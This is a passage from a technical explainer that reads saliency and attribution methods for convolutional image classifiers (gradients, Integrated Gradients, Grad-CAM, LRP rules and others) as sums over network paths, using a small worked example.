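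In the running example, s is 2 at the A pool and −1 at the B pool. The gates pass these values to the second A position and the third B position and leave 0 everywhere else. Multiplying by the batch-normalisation scales gives 2 and −2 at the convolution. Pixel 1 gets 0, pixel 2 gets 1 × 2 = 2, pixel 3 gets 1 × 2 + 1 × (−2) = 0, and pixel 4 gets (−1) × (−2) = 2. Multiplying these by the pixel values gives the map (0, 6, 0, 0) again. The same pass gives the bias terms, each of which is a shift multiplied by s at the unit where the shift enters.

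These sums are the derivatives of the output, and the recursion is ordinary backpropagation, started with a 1 at the chosen logit instead of a training error. VGG-16 has about 15.5 billion links, and the pass uses each at most once, but it returns only the total for each pixel. The recursion adds the 4 and the −4 at pixel 3 together, so seeing them separately requires stopping it partway, for example by running it once for each channel.

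A forward recursion would start at one input value, a single colour channel of one pixel, and add up, for each unit, the weights of all paths from that value to the unit. One run would cover all 1,000 logits of VGG-16 but only one input value. An attribution map requires the sums from all input values to a single logit. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 input values, and the map would require one forward run for each, although the first layers would need little computation because one pixel reaches few units there. A backward recursion computes the same map in one run.

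Forward tracing is still an efficient way to find the size of the bias part. Running the whole image through the network once, with the gates fixed and the biases removed, gives the total of all pixel paths. In the running example this total is 2 × 5 − 2 × 2 = 6, and the difference from the real output, −5, is the bias part.

### Central pixels and the effective receptive field

The number of paths varies between pixels, and this has consequences even before training. A unit's receptive field is the part of the image it depends on. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that pixels near the middle of the field reach the unit through many more paths than pixels at its edge.

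A simple case is a row of pixels and n convolutional layers with filters of width 2, all weights equal to 1, and no ReLUs or biases. Every path has weight 1, so the derivative of the output with respect to a pixel is the number of paths from that pixel. With four layers, the five pixels in the receptive field have 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 paths. With 20 layers, the middle pixel has 184,756 paths and each end pixel still has one. These counts are binomial coefficients, which approach a bell curve as n grows.

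For equal weights and filters of width k, the standard deviation of the curve is √(n(k² − 1)/12). With filters of width 3, going from 5 layers to 20 widens the full receptive field from 11 pixels to 41, but raises the standard deviation only from 1.8 to 3.7. Luo and colleagues call the region where the derivative is not negligible the effective receptive field. Its width grows with √n, so it takes up a smaller share of the full field as layers are added.

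Random weights make the path weights positive or negative, so the average derivative is zero at every pixel. But its variance is proportional to the number of paths from that pixel, so the typical size of the derivative still follows the bell curve. To include ReLUs, Luo and colleagues had to assume the gates are independent of the weights. In their simulations, the effective field grew as depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5.

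Training changes the weights but not the number of paths, and it widens the effective field. Luo and colleagues trained a residual network to label street scenes pixel by pixel. Its units had a full field 505 pixels wide. Their effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 after.

Later measurements support the main finding and complicate the formula:

- *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) fitted bell curves to trained networks and found a standard deviation of about 60 pixels for ResNet-152, whose full field is 1,451 pixels wide. The size of the effective field did not track accuracy.
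- *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) compared ResNet-101 with ResNet-152 and found that the additional layers hardly enlarged the effective field, while larger filters did.
- *CAM Back Again* (2024) found much larger effective fields in recent convolutional networks than in ResNet, but filter size was not necessarily the main cause. Networks with filters of width 31 often had larger fields than networks with filters of width 51.

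A class logit differs from the single units in these studies because it draws on every position of the last feature map. Its paths start all over the image, in similar numbers except near the borders, where far fewer start. By the same count, in VGG-16 a pixel in the middle of the image starts about 190 times as many paths as one in the corner. The trained weights may make up for some of this difference, but the architecture may be part of the reason an attribution map looks faint along the borders.

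### Short paths in residual networks

Residual networks are built from blocks with skip connections, so their paths differ in length. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) counts a whole block as one step, which gives 2ⁿ routes through a network with n blocks. The number of routes that enter exactly k blocks is the binomial coefficient "n choose k". In the paper's 110-layer network, which has 54 blocks, more than 95% of the routes enter between 19 and 35 blocks.

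They obtained the routes by substituting each block's formula y + f(y) into the next. The substitution doesn't yield separate terms, since a block that contains a ReLU applied to a sum is not the sum of the block applied to each part. Fixing the gates repairs this. Each block, apart from its constants, then multiplies its input by I + F, where F is the block's own matrix. For two blocks the product is

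(I + F₂)(I + F₁) = I + F₁ + F₂ + F₂F₁,

with one term for each route.

Veit and colleagues measured how much gradient (here, the derivative of the training error) reaches the input along routes of each length. They ran images forward through the complete trained network, which sets the gates. On the backward pass, they sent the gradient through k randomly chosen blocks and through the skip connections of all the others, repeating this 1,000 times for each k. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially as k increased. They then multiplied the average gradient size for each k by the number of routes of that length and found that almost all of the gradient came from routes through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all routes.

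One test of this was to train a new network with only 23 randomly chosen blocks active for each batch of images, which kept the paths about as short as the effective ones. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the network trained with all its blocks, and the difference was not statistically significant.

They also removed blocks from trained networks. Removing any one layer of a VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing one block of a residual network usually made no noticeable difference, although it eliminates half of the paths. Removing blocks eliminates a larger share of long paths than of short ones. With 10 of the 54 blocks gone, 34% of the paths through five blocks survive, but only about 0.04% of those through 27. Removing a block also changes the input to every later block and can flip gates there, so the remaining terms of the sum can change too.

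Other researchers quickly took up the idea of a residual network as a collection of shallow ones. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) used it to argue for wider blocks instead of more of them, and *On residual network depth* (2025) still starts from it. To measure how much gradient routes of each length carry, Veit and colleagues multiplied the average size of a route's gradient by the number of routes. This ignores signs, which matters more for attribution than for training. Routes of the same length can cancel, just as the two paths from pixel 3 do, so the result measures each length's gradient before cancellation. Each length's share of the total after cancellation could be quite different.

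## Gradient-based saliency maps read as path sums

Adding up the weights of all paths from each pixel gives the plain gradient, which is itself a saliency map. Most other saliency maps computed by backpropagation change one thing about this sum. They multiply it by the pixel values, add the bias paths, alter the gates, average over several images or stop the paths at a late layer. The table gives the results for the running example, which has pixels 1, 3, 2 and 0 and an output of 1.

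| Method | What it adds up | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Path weights | (0, 2, 0, 2) |
| Gradient times input | Path weights times pixel values | (0, 6, 0, 0) |
| FullGrad | The same plus the bias paths, rescaled and without signs | (0, 1.67, 1, 1) |
| Guided Backpropagation | Path weights, with negative sums set to zero at each ReLU | (0, 2, 2, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients from black | Path weights averaged while the image fades in, times pixel values | (0, 3.6, −1.6, 0) |
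| SmoothGrad with noise of 0.3 | Path weights averaged over noisy copies | (0.02, 1.83, 0.33, 1.83) |
| Grad-CAM | Path weights from the last feature maps, averaged over positions, times those maps | (1.33, 1.11, 0.67, 0) |

### The gradient, and the gradient times the image

The plain gradient map gives pixel p the value

∂y/∂xₚ = Σ over paths from p (path weight).

Pixel 4 gets 2 although it contributes nothing to the output, and pixel 3 gets 0 because its two paths cancel. Simonyan and colleagues plotted the absolute value of the gradient, and for colour images they kept the largest absolute value across the three channels at each pixel. They took the absolute value after the sum over paths, so it cannot undo the cancellation.

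Gradient times input multiplies each of these sums by the pixel's value, giving xₚ × ∂y/∂xₚ, the pixel part of the path-sum identity. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) found that this improved saliency maps substantially. It also showed that the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes shares of the output backward, gives the same map in piecewise linear networks.

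Shrikumar and colleagues describe the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. In the path reading, it is instead an exact contribution with the gates held fixed. The two readings differ in the running example, where the map adds up to 6 but blackening the whole image lowers the output by only 2, from 1 to −1. Blackening removes the pixels' 6, but it also closes the A gates, which removes the −4 from channel A's shift. Lim and colleagues note that the higher-order terms of the Taylor series vanish in a ReLU network, but this makes the estimate exact only within one affine piece, and the black image lies in a different piece.

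Multiplying the gradient by the image hides every pixel with the value 0, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad*. If 0 encodes black, the map for a black ball on a white background will leave out the ball. They also warn that some of the map's sharpness may come from the image itself, since an edge in the image produces an edge in the product even where the gradient has none.

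For the contributions to add up to the output, the gradients must keep their signs. *Privileged Attribution Constrained Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition* (Bonnard, Dapogny and colleagues, 2022) gives the contribution of a feature-map entry as its value times the absolute gradient, and calls this exact. At the pools of the running example, that formula gives 3 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 11, while keeping the signs gives 6 − 5 = 1, which is the output.

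### FullGrad and the missing constant

The bias paths have no pixel to start from, so gradient times input leaves them out. FullGrad, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, introduced, puts them back. Its starting point is the path-sum identity in derivative form:

y = Σ over pixels (xₚ × ∂y/∂xₚ) + Σ over biases (b × ∂y/∂b).

The biases here include the shifts from batch normalisation. Srinivas and Fleuret call these implicit biases and found that they are often much larger than the explicit ones. For other nonlinear functions, any difference between the output and the slope times the input also counts as an implicit bias. A sigmoid at an input of 0 has an implicit bias of 0.5.

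In a convolutional layer, each channel adds the same bias at every position, but each position has its own path weight to the output, so the channel's bias contributions form a small map. In the running example, this map is (0, −4, 0) for channel A and (0, 0, −1) for channel B. FullGrad takes the absolute value of each map, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 and stretches it to the size of the image. It then adds these maps to the pixel map, which is processed the same way and becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). Stretching three positions over four pixels, with the ends aligned, turns channel A's map into (0, 0.67, 0.67, 0) and channel B's into (0, 0, 0.33, 1). The total is (0, 1.67, 1, 1).

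These numbers no longer add up to the output, and the rescaling has made the −1 count as much as the −4. Srinivas and Fleuret say that the map is approximate and that only the full list of contributions is exact. Splitting each shift's contribution equally between the two pixels that its unit covers would keep the total of 1 and give (0, 4, −2.5, −0.5). But the equal split is as much a convention as stretching is, because the network does not tie a constant to any particular pixel in the patch.

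FullGrad also drops the signs, so large bias terms that cancel in the output, like the −10 and 10 of the copying network described earlier, cannot cancel in its map.

Srinivas and Fleuret proved that the conflict between weak dependence and completeness, described in the first section, affects every pixel map. Weak dependence again means that the map depends only on the weights and constant of the image's affine piece. Completeness is a weaker requirement here than in Integrated Gradients. Some fixed formula must recover the output from the map and the image, but the map need not add up to the output.

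The proof is by counting parameters. An affine function of D pixels has D weights and a constant, or D + 1 numbers, while a map has only D. Two different affine functions must therefore share a map. If completeness held, they would have to give the same output for every image on the piece, which two different affine functions cannot do. In the running example, the image is on the piece 2 × pixel 2 + 2 × pixel 4 − 5. Adding 1 to the output raises the constant to −4 but leaves the gradient map unchanged, so the map and the image don't determine the output.

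The counting step tacitly assumes that the map varies continuously with the parameters. Without this assumption, one could pack five numbers into four by interleaving their digits, though the result would be useless as a heatmap. In a version of the theorem for methods with a baseline image, the two properties can coexist in two cases, when the network has no biases or when the image and the baseline are on the same piece.

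The theorem does not apply to the full list of contributions, because the list has more entries than the image has pixels. FullGrad combines the entries into one image, so the theorem does apply to that image, as the FullGrad paper acknowledges.

### Guided Backpropagation clips sums, not paths

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, built a network in which convolutions with a stride of 2 replaced max pooling. The older DeconvNet method did not give sharp pictures for its higher layers, so they devised Guided Backpropagation. Let z be a unit's pre-activation and s the signal that reaches the unit on the backward pass. The three rules for a ReLU are:

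- The gradient passes s on if z is positive.
- DeconvNet passes s on if s is positive.
- Guided Backpropagation passes s on if both are positive.

In the running example, s is 2 at the second A position and −1 at the third B position. The rule sets the −1 to zero, which removes channel B, and the 2 reaches pixels 2 and 3 through filter A, so the map is (0, 2, 2, 0). Pixel 3 appears because the rule removes the negative path that cancelled its positive one. Pixel 4 disappears even though its path weight is positive. That weight is the product of two negative steps and a positive one, and the rule zeroes the signal after the first negative step, from the output back to the B pool, before the second can make it positive again. Springenberg and colleagues say that the method computes an "imputed" version of the gradient.

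A common explanation of these maps is that they count only paths on which every step is positive. For example, Joshi and Guerzhoy (2023), in *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*, write that the highlighted pixels activate features on the way to the output and never suppress any. They used the method on a network that detects a photograph's orientation, and one of their maps suggested that the network had mistaken a wine glass for a light fixture.

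*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) correctly describes the Guided Backpropagation rule as masking units. This is not generally the same as keeping only the all-positive paths, because the backward signal s at a unit is already a sum over paths. Suppose a single pixel has the value 1 and a hidden unit h copies it. Two further units compute u = ReLU(3h) and v = ReLU(10 − h), and the output is u + v. All the ReLUs are active. On the backward pass, h receives 3 from u and −1 from v, a total of 2. The total is positive, so Guided Backpropagation passes it on, and the pixel gets 2. Counting only all-positive paths would give 3, because it would leave out the −1 from the path through v, which the pixel suppresses.

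The error can also go the other way. If v is ReLU(10 − 5h) instead, h receives 3 − 5 = −2, and the rule sets this value to zero. The pixel then gets nothing, even though the path through u has only positive steps.

Negative steps also survive at the bottom of the network, where there is no ReLU between the first filters and the pixels. Changing the output of the running example to y = 2A + B gives the guided map (0, 2, 4, −2). The −2 at pixel 4 comes from the negative weight in filter B.

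Joshi and Guerzhoy also make a weaker claim, that a pixel stands out only if at least one open path from it has positive steps all the way. This is true of positive map values, because a positive value requires a positive step into some unit with a positive signal, that signal requires a positive step into another such unit, and so on up to the output. But other paths can also contribute to the value, and some can contribute more than the all-positive path.

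### Averaging over images: Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad

Integrated Gradients leaves the gates alone but looks at more than one image. With a baseline x′ and an image x, pixel p gets

(xₚ − x′ₚ) × average over α from 0 to 1 of ∂y/∂xₚ at x′ + α(x − x′).

If a path's other steps are fixed, the average multiplies its weight by the fraction of the route on which all its gates are open. From a black baseline, the running example's image at stage α is (α, 3α, 2α, 0). The second A position has the pre-activation 5α − 2, which becomes positive at α = 0.4, so paths through it are open for 0.6 of the route. The third B position is open all the way. The contributions are therefore

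- pixel 2 through A: 3 × 2 × 0.6 = 3.6
- pixel 3 through A: 2 × 2 × 0.6 = 2.4
- pixel 3 through B: 2 × (−2) × 1 = −4

and the map is (0, 3.6, −1.6, 0). It adds up to 2, the difference between the output of 1 and the black image's output of −1.

Under gradient times input, the two pixels together contributed 6 + 4 = 10 through channel A. Under Integrated Gradients they contribute 6, because their attributions now include A's shift of −4. The shift is divided between the pixels in proportion to their contributions, which had to offset it before A's gate could open. The shift of channel B remains in the black image's output, because B's gate was open from the start.

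Integrated Gradients is complete, so by the theorem it cannot satisfy weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. From a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are (2.5, 3.5) at the point (1.5, 1.5) but (10, 6) at (4, 4), although x₁ has three times the weight of x₂ at both points. No ReLU network can compute this function, because it is 0 everywhere else and therefore discontinuous, but the effect also occurs in the running example. Doubling every pixel keeps the image on the same affine piece, so the gradient stays at (0, 2, 0, 2), but the Integrated Gradients map changes from (0, 3.6, −1.6, 0) to (0, 9.6, −1.6, 0).

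Sundararajan and colleagues defended their method with axioms. Only methods that integrate gradients along a route between images always satisfy completeness, linearity, independence from the network's internal wiring, and zero credit for an input that doesn't affect the output. Among those methods, only the one that uses a straight route treats interchangeable inputs alike. Later work derived the same method from other sets of axioms. Sarpong and Commey accept these derivations as support for the method, but add that each one fixes the kind of attribution and the route in advance.

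SmoothGrad averages over images near the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues add random noise to every pixel, compute the gradient and repeat:

map = (1/n) × Σ over n noisy copies (gradient at x + noise).

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Each path is weighted by the share of noisy copies in which it is open. For the running example, let σ be 0.3, a tenth of the pixel range. The largest A value moves to the first position in about 1% of copies, and the largest B value moves to the second in about 9%. With many copies, the map approaches (0.02, 1.83, 0.33, 1.83). The contributions at pixel 3 no longer cancel exactly, and pixel 1 gets a little credit from paths that are closed in the original image.

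Smilkov and colleagues tried SmoothGrad on Inception v3, an image classifier, and judged the maps by eye. Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked best, and using more than 50 noisy copies of an image made little further difference. In a random sample of 200 images, they found the SmoothGrad maps consistently more coherent than maps from the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. They had no independent measure of quality, so this shows only that the maps look better.

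Some noisy copies are not valid images. In the running example, half of the copies give pixel 4 a negative brightness, which is out of range if 0 is the darkest possible value. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of SmoothGrad's remaining noise to such out-of-range samples and puts their share as high as 12.6%.

### Grad-CAM stops the paths early

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, computes path weights only as far down as a chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one. Let Aᵏ be channel k of that layer after the ReLU, and Z the number of positions in it. The method gives each channel one weight, the average gradient over its positions, and then adds up the channels:

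αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ over positions (∂y/∂Aᵏ at that position), map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ).

In the running example, channel A after the ReLU is (2, 3, 0) and channel B is (0, 3, 5). The gradients are (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, −1), and their averages give channel weights of 2/3 and −1/3. The weighted sum is (1.33, 1, −1.67). The final ReLU sets the negative entry to zero, and stretching the result over four pixels gives (1.33, 1.11, 0.67, 0).

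The brightest pixel is pixel 1, even though no open path starts there, because Grad-CAM averages the gradients within each channel. This spreads the path weight of the position selected by the max pool over the whole channel, so a position that was not selected gets credit for its large value. Multiplying each entry by its own gradient, without averaging, gives (0, 6, −5), which adds up to the output of 1. With averaging, the entries of the weighted sum before the ReLU add up to 0.67, which is the output this network would have if its max pools were average pools. For networks that end in average pooling followed by one linear layer, the gradients within a channel are equal, so the averaging changes nothing and Grad-CAM reduces to an older method called CAM. In that case, Grad-CAM's map before the final ReLU is an exact path sum from the chosen layer, apart from the bias of the last layer.

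The final ReLU in Grad-CAM discards evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues added it because maps without it sometimes highlighted more than the chosen object and located that object less accurately.

For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for the two classes, while Grad-CAM highlighted each animal separately. In a network like VGG-16, the paths to the two logits differ only in their last link, so the two pixel maps share all their other steps. Grad-CAM stops before those shared steps can dominate its map. This plausibly explains the difference, though the comparison does not test it. To recover fine detail, they multiply the Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation maps, which gives (0, 2.22, 1.33, 0) in the running example. The product of two path sums is not itself a path sum, and its size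 has no simple meaning.

### Noise, sign and resolution

Plain gradient maps of photographs look grainy, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still describes them as noisy. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists three proposed explanations. The grain may accurately show scattered pixels that the network uses. It may come from meaningless local jumps in the gradient. Or important features may not stand out because the score has levelled off, leaving them with small gradients.

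The path sum supports the idea that local jumps in the gradient explain the grain in saliency maps, since a flipped gate adds or removes every path through its unit at once. Smilkov and colleagues changed an image gradually, by a total amount too small to see, and found that the gradient at one pixel varied considerably while the classification stayed correct. They conjectured that these jumps cause the visible grain.

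Some of the grain comes from the architecture. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) applies a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 and a stride of 2 to an image of ones, then adds up the results. Each pixel has one path to the sum, so the gradient is −1 at one pixel in four and 1 at the others, which forms a regular pattern although the image is uniform. Max pooling has a similar effect because it opens one path in each block and closes the rest. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) measured how quickly the gradient varies from pixel to pixel at each stage of trained networks. Max pooling added fine checkerboard patterns, which were weaker in a ResNet-50 with average pooling. In a trained VGG-16, the other operations seemed to smooth the gradient.

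Bonnard and colleagues encountered the same gates while training networks to recognise facial expressions. They rewarded a network for attribution maps that matched a smooth picture of the eyes, mouth and other landmarks. The benefit dropped at two layers directly before a max pool, where three of every four map entries are zero. They concluded that these zeros caused the drop, because a map with so many zeros cannot resemble a smooth picture.

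Even without these patterns, a sum of many positive and negative terms with no common structure looks random. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) proved that the gradient map of an untrained three-layer convolutional network approaches pure Gaussian noise as the number of filters grows. Training adds structure, but we cannot tell from the path sum how much of the remaining graininess reflects something the network has learned.

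The sign of a gradient means something different from the sign of a contribution. In Smilkov and colleagues' example of a ball detector, a dark ball on a bright background can have negative gradients, because brightening it would make it stand out less, while a white ball on a dark background can have positive ones. The pixels may be equally important in both cases, so taking the absolute value often gives a clearer map for photographs. In a contribution map, a negative value means that the pixel lowered the total. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states more generally that completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning.

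Taking absolute values helps with some tasks and hurts with others. Srinivas and Fleuret used saliency maps to choose which pixels to erase from a handwritten 8 to turn it into a 3. FullGrad did better at this without the absolute value, since the task depends on telling evidence for the 8 from evidence against it. On their two main tests, which only measure how well a map identifies the pixels that matter, FullGrad did worse without the absolute value and the rescaling.

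Resolution depends on where the paths stop. In VGG-16, the last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 positions for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, so each cell of a Grad-CAM map covers a square 16 pixels wide. The paths below that layer spread over a wider area, and stretching the map to the size of the image replaces them with interpolation. A bright cell therefore shows which late units mattered, but only roughly which pixels fed them. The coarse map can still be better at finding objects. When Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes around the highlighted regions on ImageNet, Grad-CAM had an error rate of 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for boxes based on plain gradients.

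These maps are still used in medicine. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 studies of computer analysis of tissue images. They describe backpropagation-based maps as familiar tools in the field, but object that the gradient is "correlational rather than causal". As a claim about the network itself, this is too strong for the plain gradient, which gives the exact effect of a sufficiently small change to a pixel. The gradient does not give the effect of blacking out a region, which can flip many gates, and it does not show whether the highlighted tissue is related to the disease.

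Writing the maps as path sums also does not determine which baseline a user should choose. Replacing the black baseline in the running example with a uniform grey of 2 changes the Integrated Gradients map from (0, 3.6, −1.6, 0) to (0, 2, 0, −4). Pixel 4 is black, so it had no credit with the black baseline. It now has the value with the largest magnitude because it differs most from grey. The grey image's output is 3, and the map correctly adds up to 1 − 3 = −2.

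## Relevance rules: passing on shares instead of weights

The gradient's backward pass gives each unit the total weight of the paths from that unit to the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, instead passes back shares of the output. It starts with the whole logit at the output unit. Each unit then divides the amount it receives among its inputs, according to how much each contributed to the unit's value. The amount that reaches a unit or pixel is its relevance.

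On a ReLU network, the simplest way of dividing the relevance gives gradient times input again. Most LRP rules in use deliberately differ from it to get less noisy maps, but they can give different maps for two networks with exactly the same output.

### The basic rule

Let aᵢ be the value of unit i and wᵢⱼ the weight from unit i to unit j, so that i contributes aᵢwᵢⱼ to j. The basic rule, as *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth* (2016) states it, is

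Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ.

Here R is relevance, zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to unit j, and 0/0 counts as 0. If we count a bias as one more input with the value 1, zⱼ is the unit's pre-activation.

In the running example, the output of 1 is the sum of 6 from the A pool and −5 from the B pool, and these numbers are the pools' relevances. A share can therefore be negative or larger than the whole. Each max pool passes all its relevance to its largest entry. At the second A position, the pre-activation is 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, and the relevance of 6 splits into 6 for pixel 2, 4 for pixel 3 and −4 for the shift. At the third B position, the pre-activation is 4 + 0 + 1 = 5, and the relevance of −5 splits into −4 for pixel 3, 0 for pixel 4 and −1 for the shift. The pixel totals are (0, 6, 0, 0), the same as gradient times input.

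To see why this always happens, follow one path from pixel p through units j and k to the output y. Its share of the output is

y × (aₖwₖ / y) × (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) × (xₚwₚⱼ / zⱼ),

where wₖ is the weight from k to the output. On an open path every ReLU passes its input through unchanged, so aⱼ = zⱼ and aₖ = zₖ. Each denominator cancels against the value in the neighbouring factor, and only xₚ × wₚⱼ × wⱼₖ × wₖ remains. On a closed path one of the values is 0, so the whole product is 0. Adding up the paths gives the pixel part of the path-sum identity.

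Ancona and colleagues proved the general version, which uses the ratio of output to input, in place of the slope, as the factor for each nonlinear step. The ratio and the slope are equal for a ReLU but can differ greatly for a sigmoid. At an input of 0.01, a sigmoid's slope is 0.25, but its output is about 0.5, so the ratio is about 50.

### Where the biases go

The cancellation works only if the denominator includes the bias. Some versions of the rule leave it out, so each unit on a path contributes a leftover factor equal to the unit's value divided by the sum of its inputs' contributions without the bias. In the running example, this factor is 3/5 at the second A position and 5/4 at the third B position, and the map becomes (0, 3.6, −2.6, 0). The map adds up to 1, the full output, because these versions assign the constants' shares to the pixels.

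Ling and colleagues used a compromise for their Go network, in which positive biases keep their share and the share of negative biases is reassigned to the inputs. For the running example, this gives (0, 3.6, −1.6, 0). Integrated Gradients gives the same map from a black baseline, because channel A's gate is open for the same 3/5 of the route from black.

Leaving the bias out of the denominator can also make the rule unstable. Suppose a unit receives 5 and −4.9 from two inputs and has a bias of 3, so its value is 3.1. With the bias in the denominator, a relevance of 3.1 splits into 5, −4.9 and 3. Without it, the denominator is 0.1, and the inputs get 155 and −151.9. In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) call division by small values the main drawback of LRP, but they criticise the formula without the bias. They trained a small fully connected network on handwritten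 digits with uneven grey backgrounds and found that the basic rule's maps were not very relevant to the digits. They were also disappointed by the maps for VGG-16. The derivation shows that the small denominators cancel when the bias is included, though the map is then as grainy as gradient times input.

### The epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules

The epsilon rule adds a small positive number ε to each denominator. *ECQx* (2021), a paper on using relevance to compress networks, describes ε as absorbing relevance where the contributions to a unit are weak or contradict each other. The rule multiplies each open path's usual contribution by z/(z + ε) for every unit the path passes through, where z is the unit's pre-activation. With ε = 1, a unit with a pre-activation of 99 keeps 99% of its relevance, and one with a pre-activation of 1 keeps half.

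When ε is much larger than z, the factor is close to z/ε, and each path is in effect weighted by the values of all the units on it. Nyiri and Gibaru's own method, R-LRP, produces a very similar weighting by dividing each contribution by the number of inputs instead of by the sum of the contributions. This removes the small denominators and leaves no setting to tune, but a strongly active unit increases the weight of every path through it, even though its value already results from the paths below it.

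The gamma rule replaces each weight w by w + γw⁺, where w⁺ is w if w is positive and 0 otherwise. Setting γ = 0 gives the basic rule. A larger γ favours positive contributions, and the effect of negative ones approaches zero as γ grows.

The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. The positive contributions to a unit share α times its relevance, and the negative contributions share −β times its relevance, with α − β = 1. (Nyiri and Gibaru write the same rule with a plus sign and a negative β.) The common settings are α = 2, β = 1 and α = 1, β = 0. The second, also called the z⁺ rule, ignores negative contributions.

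The maps for the running example, with biases in the denominators, are:

| Rule | Map |
|---|---|
| Basic | (0, 6, 0, 0) |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | (0, 2.25, −0.17, 0) |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (0, 1.29, 0.29, 0) |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | (0, 2.4, 0, 0) |
| z⁺ | (0, 0.6, 0.4, 0) |

The z⁺ rule assigns the whole output of 1 to the A pool, because channel B's contribution is negative. At the second A position, the positive contributions are 3 and 2, so pixel 2 gets 3/5 and pixel 3 gets 2/5. The shift of −2 gets nothing because it is negative.

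With α = 2 and β = 1, channel B counts again. The A pool gets 2 and the B pool −1, and pixel 3 receives 1.6 through one channel and −1.6 through the other. Setting α − β = 1 makes the relevance add up to the output only if every unit has contributions of both signs, a condition people usually leave out. The third B position has only positive contributions, so it passes on twice its relevance. As a result, the total, including the biases, is 0 instead of 1.

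In practice, people use different rules at different depths. *ECQx* uses the epsilon rule for fully connected layers and α = 2, β = 1 for convolutions. *Learning Domain Invariant Representations by Joint Wasserstein Distance Minimization* (2021) uses γ = 0.25 for layers 1 to 17 and γ = 0 for layers 18 to 35, so its backward pass through the upper half of the network is plain gradient times input.

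### Excitation Backprop as a random walk

Under the z⁺ rule, the shares at each unit are never negative and add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. Excitation Backprop, which gives the same maps as z⁺, uses them this way. A random walk starts at the output and repeatedly moves from the current unit to one of its inputs, chosen with probability equal to that input's share. A pixel's relevance is the output times the probability that the walk ends there.

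In the running example, the walk always moves from the output to the A pool and then to the second A position. It ends at pixel 2 with probability 0.6 or at pixel 3 with probability 0.4. If a unit on the way had a positive bias, some walks would end at the bias.

The walk follows only paths on which every step contributes positively. People often wrongly describe Guided Backpropagation this way. The walk also multiplies each remaining path's gradient-times-input contribution by aⱼ/z⁺ⱼ at every unit j, including the output, where z⁺ⱼ is the sum of the positive contributions to unit j. For pixel 2, this gives 6 × 3/5 × 1/6 = 0.6.

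The negative contributions therefore affect the map only by lowering these factors. If the output were y = 2A − 0.1B, it would be 5.5, and the map would be (0, 3.3, 2.2, 0). Channel B would have a tenth of its former influence on the output, but pixels 2 and 3 would still share the relevance in the ratio 3 to 2. Neither map shows that pixel 3 also lowers the output through channel B.

### VisualBackProp multiplies activations

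VisualBackProp ignores the network's weights when it works backward from the deepest layer to the image. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) developed it to debug networks that steer a car from camera images, so they needed a map for every frame in real time. The method averages each convolutional layer's feature maps, after the ReLU, into one map per layer. It enlarges the deepest map to the size of the previous layer's map by running a convolution backward with all weights set to 1. It then multiplies the two maps position by position and repeats these steps with the result until it reaches the image.

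Their theorem states what this procedure computes in a network without pooling. Up to a constant factor, the value for pixel p is

xₚ × Σ over paths from p (product of the values of all units on the path).

The proof matches each operation to a part of the formula. Averaging the channels adds up the paths through different feature maps, and enlarging with weights of 1 adds up the paths through different patches. Multiplying the maps multiplies the values along each path, so a unit with the value 0 removes all paths through it.

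If we skip the max pool in the running example, the channel averages at the three positions are 1, 3 and 2.5. Enlarging them gives (1, 4, 5.5, 2.5), and multiplying by the pixels gives (1, 12, 11, 0). This calculation does not use the output weights of 2 and −1, so a network that computed B − 2A would get the same map, even though every contribution to its output would have the opposite sign.

Bojarski and colleagues see the formula as an approximation to the path sum of the basic rule with biases left out of the denominators. The formula differs from that sum by one factor per step, which contains the step's weight. Bojarski and colleagues argue that these factors make little difference for small filters because there are few paths. This argument is not convincing, because the product of the factors along a single path can be negative and even the 3 × 3 filters of VGG-16 give about 10⁵⁶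 paths.

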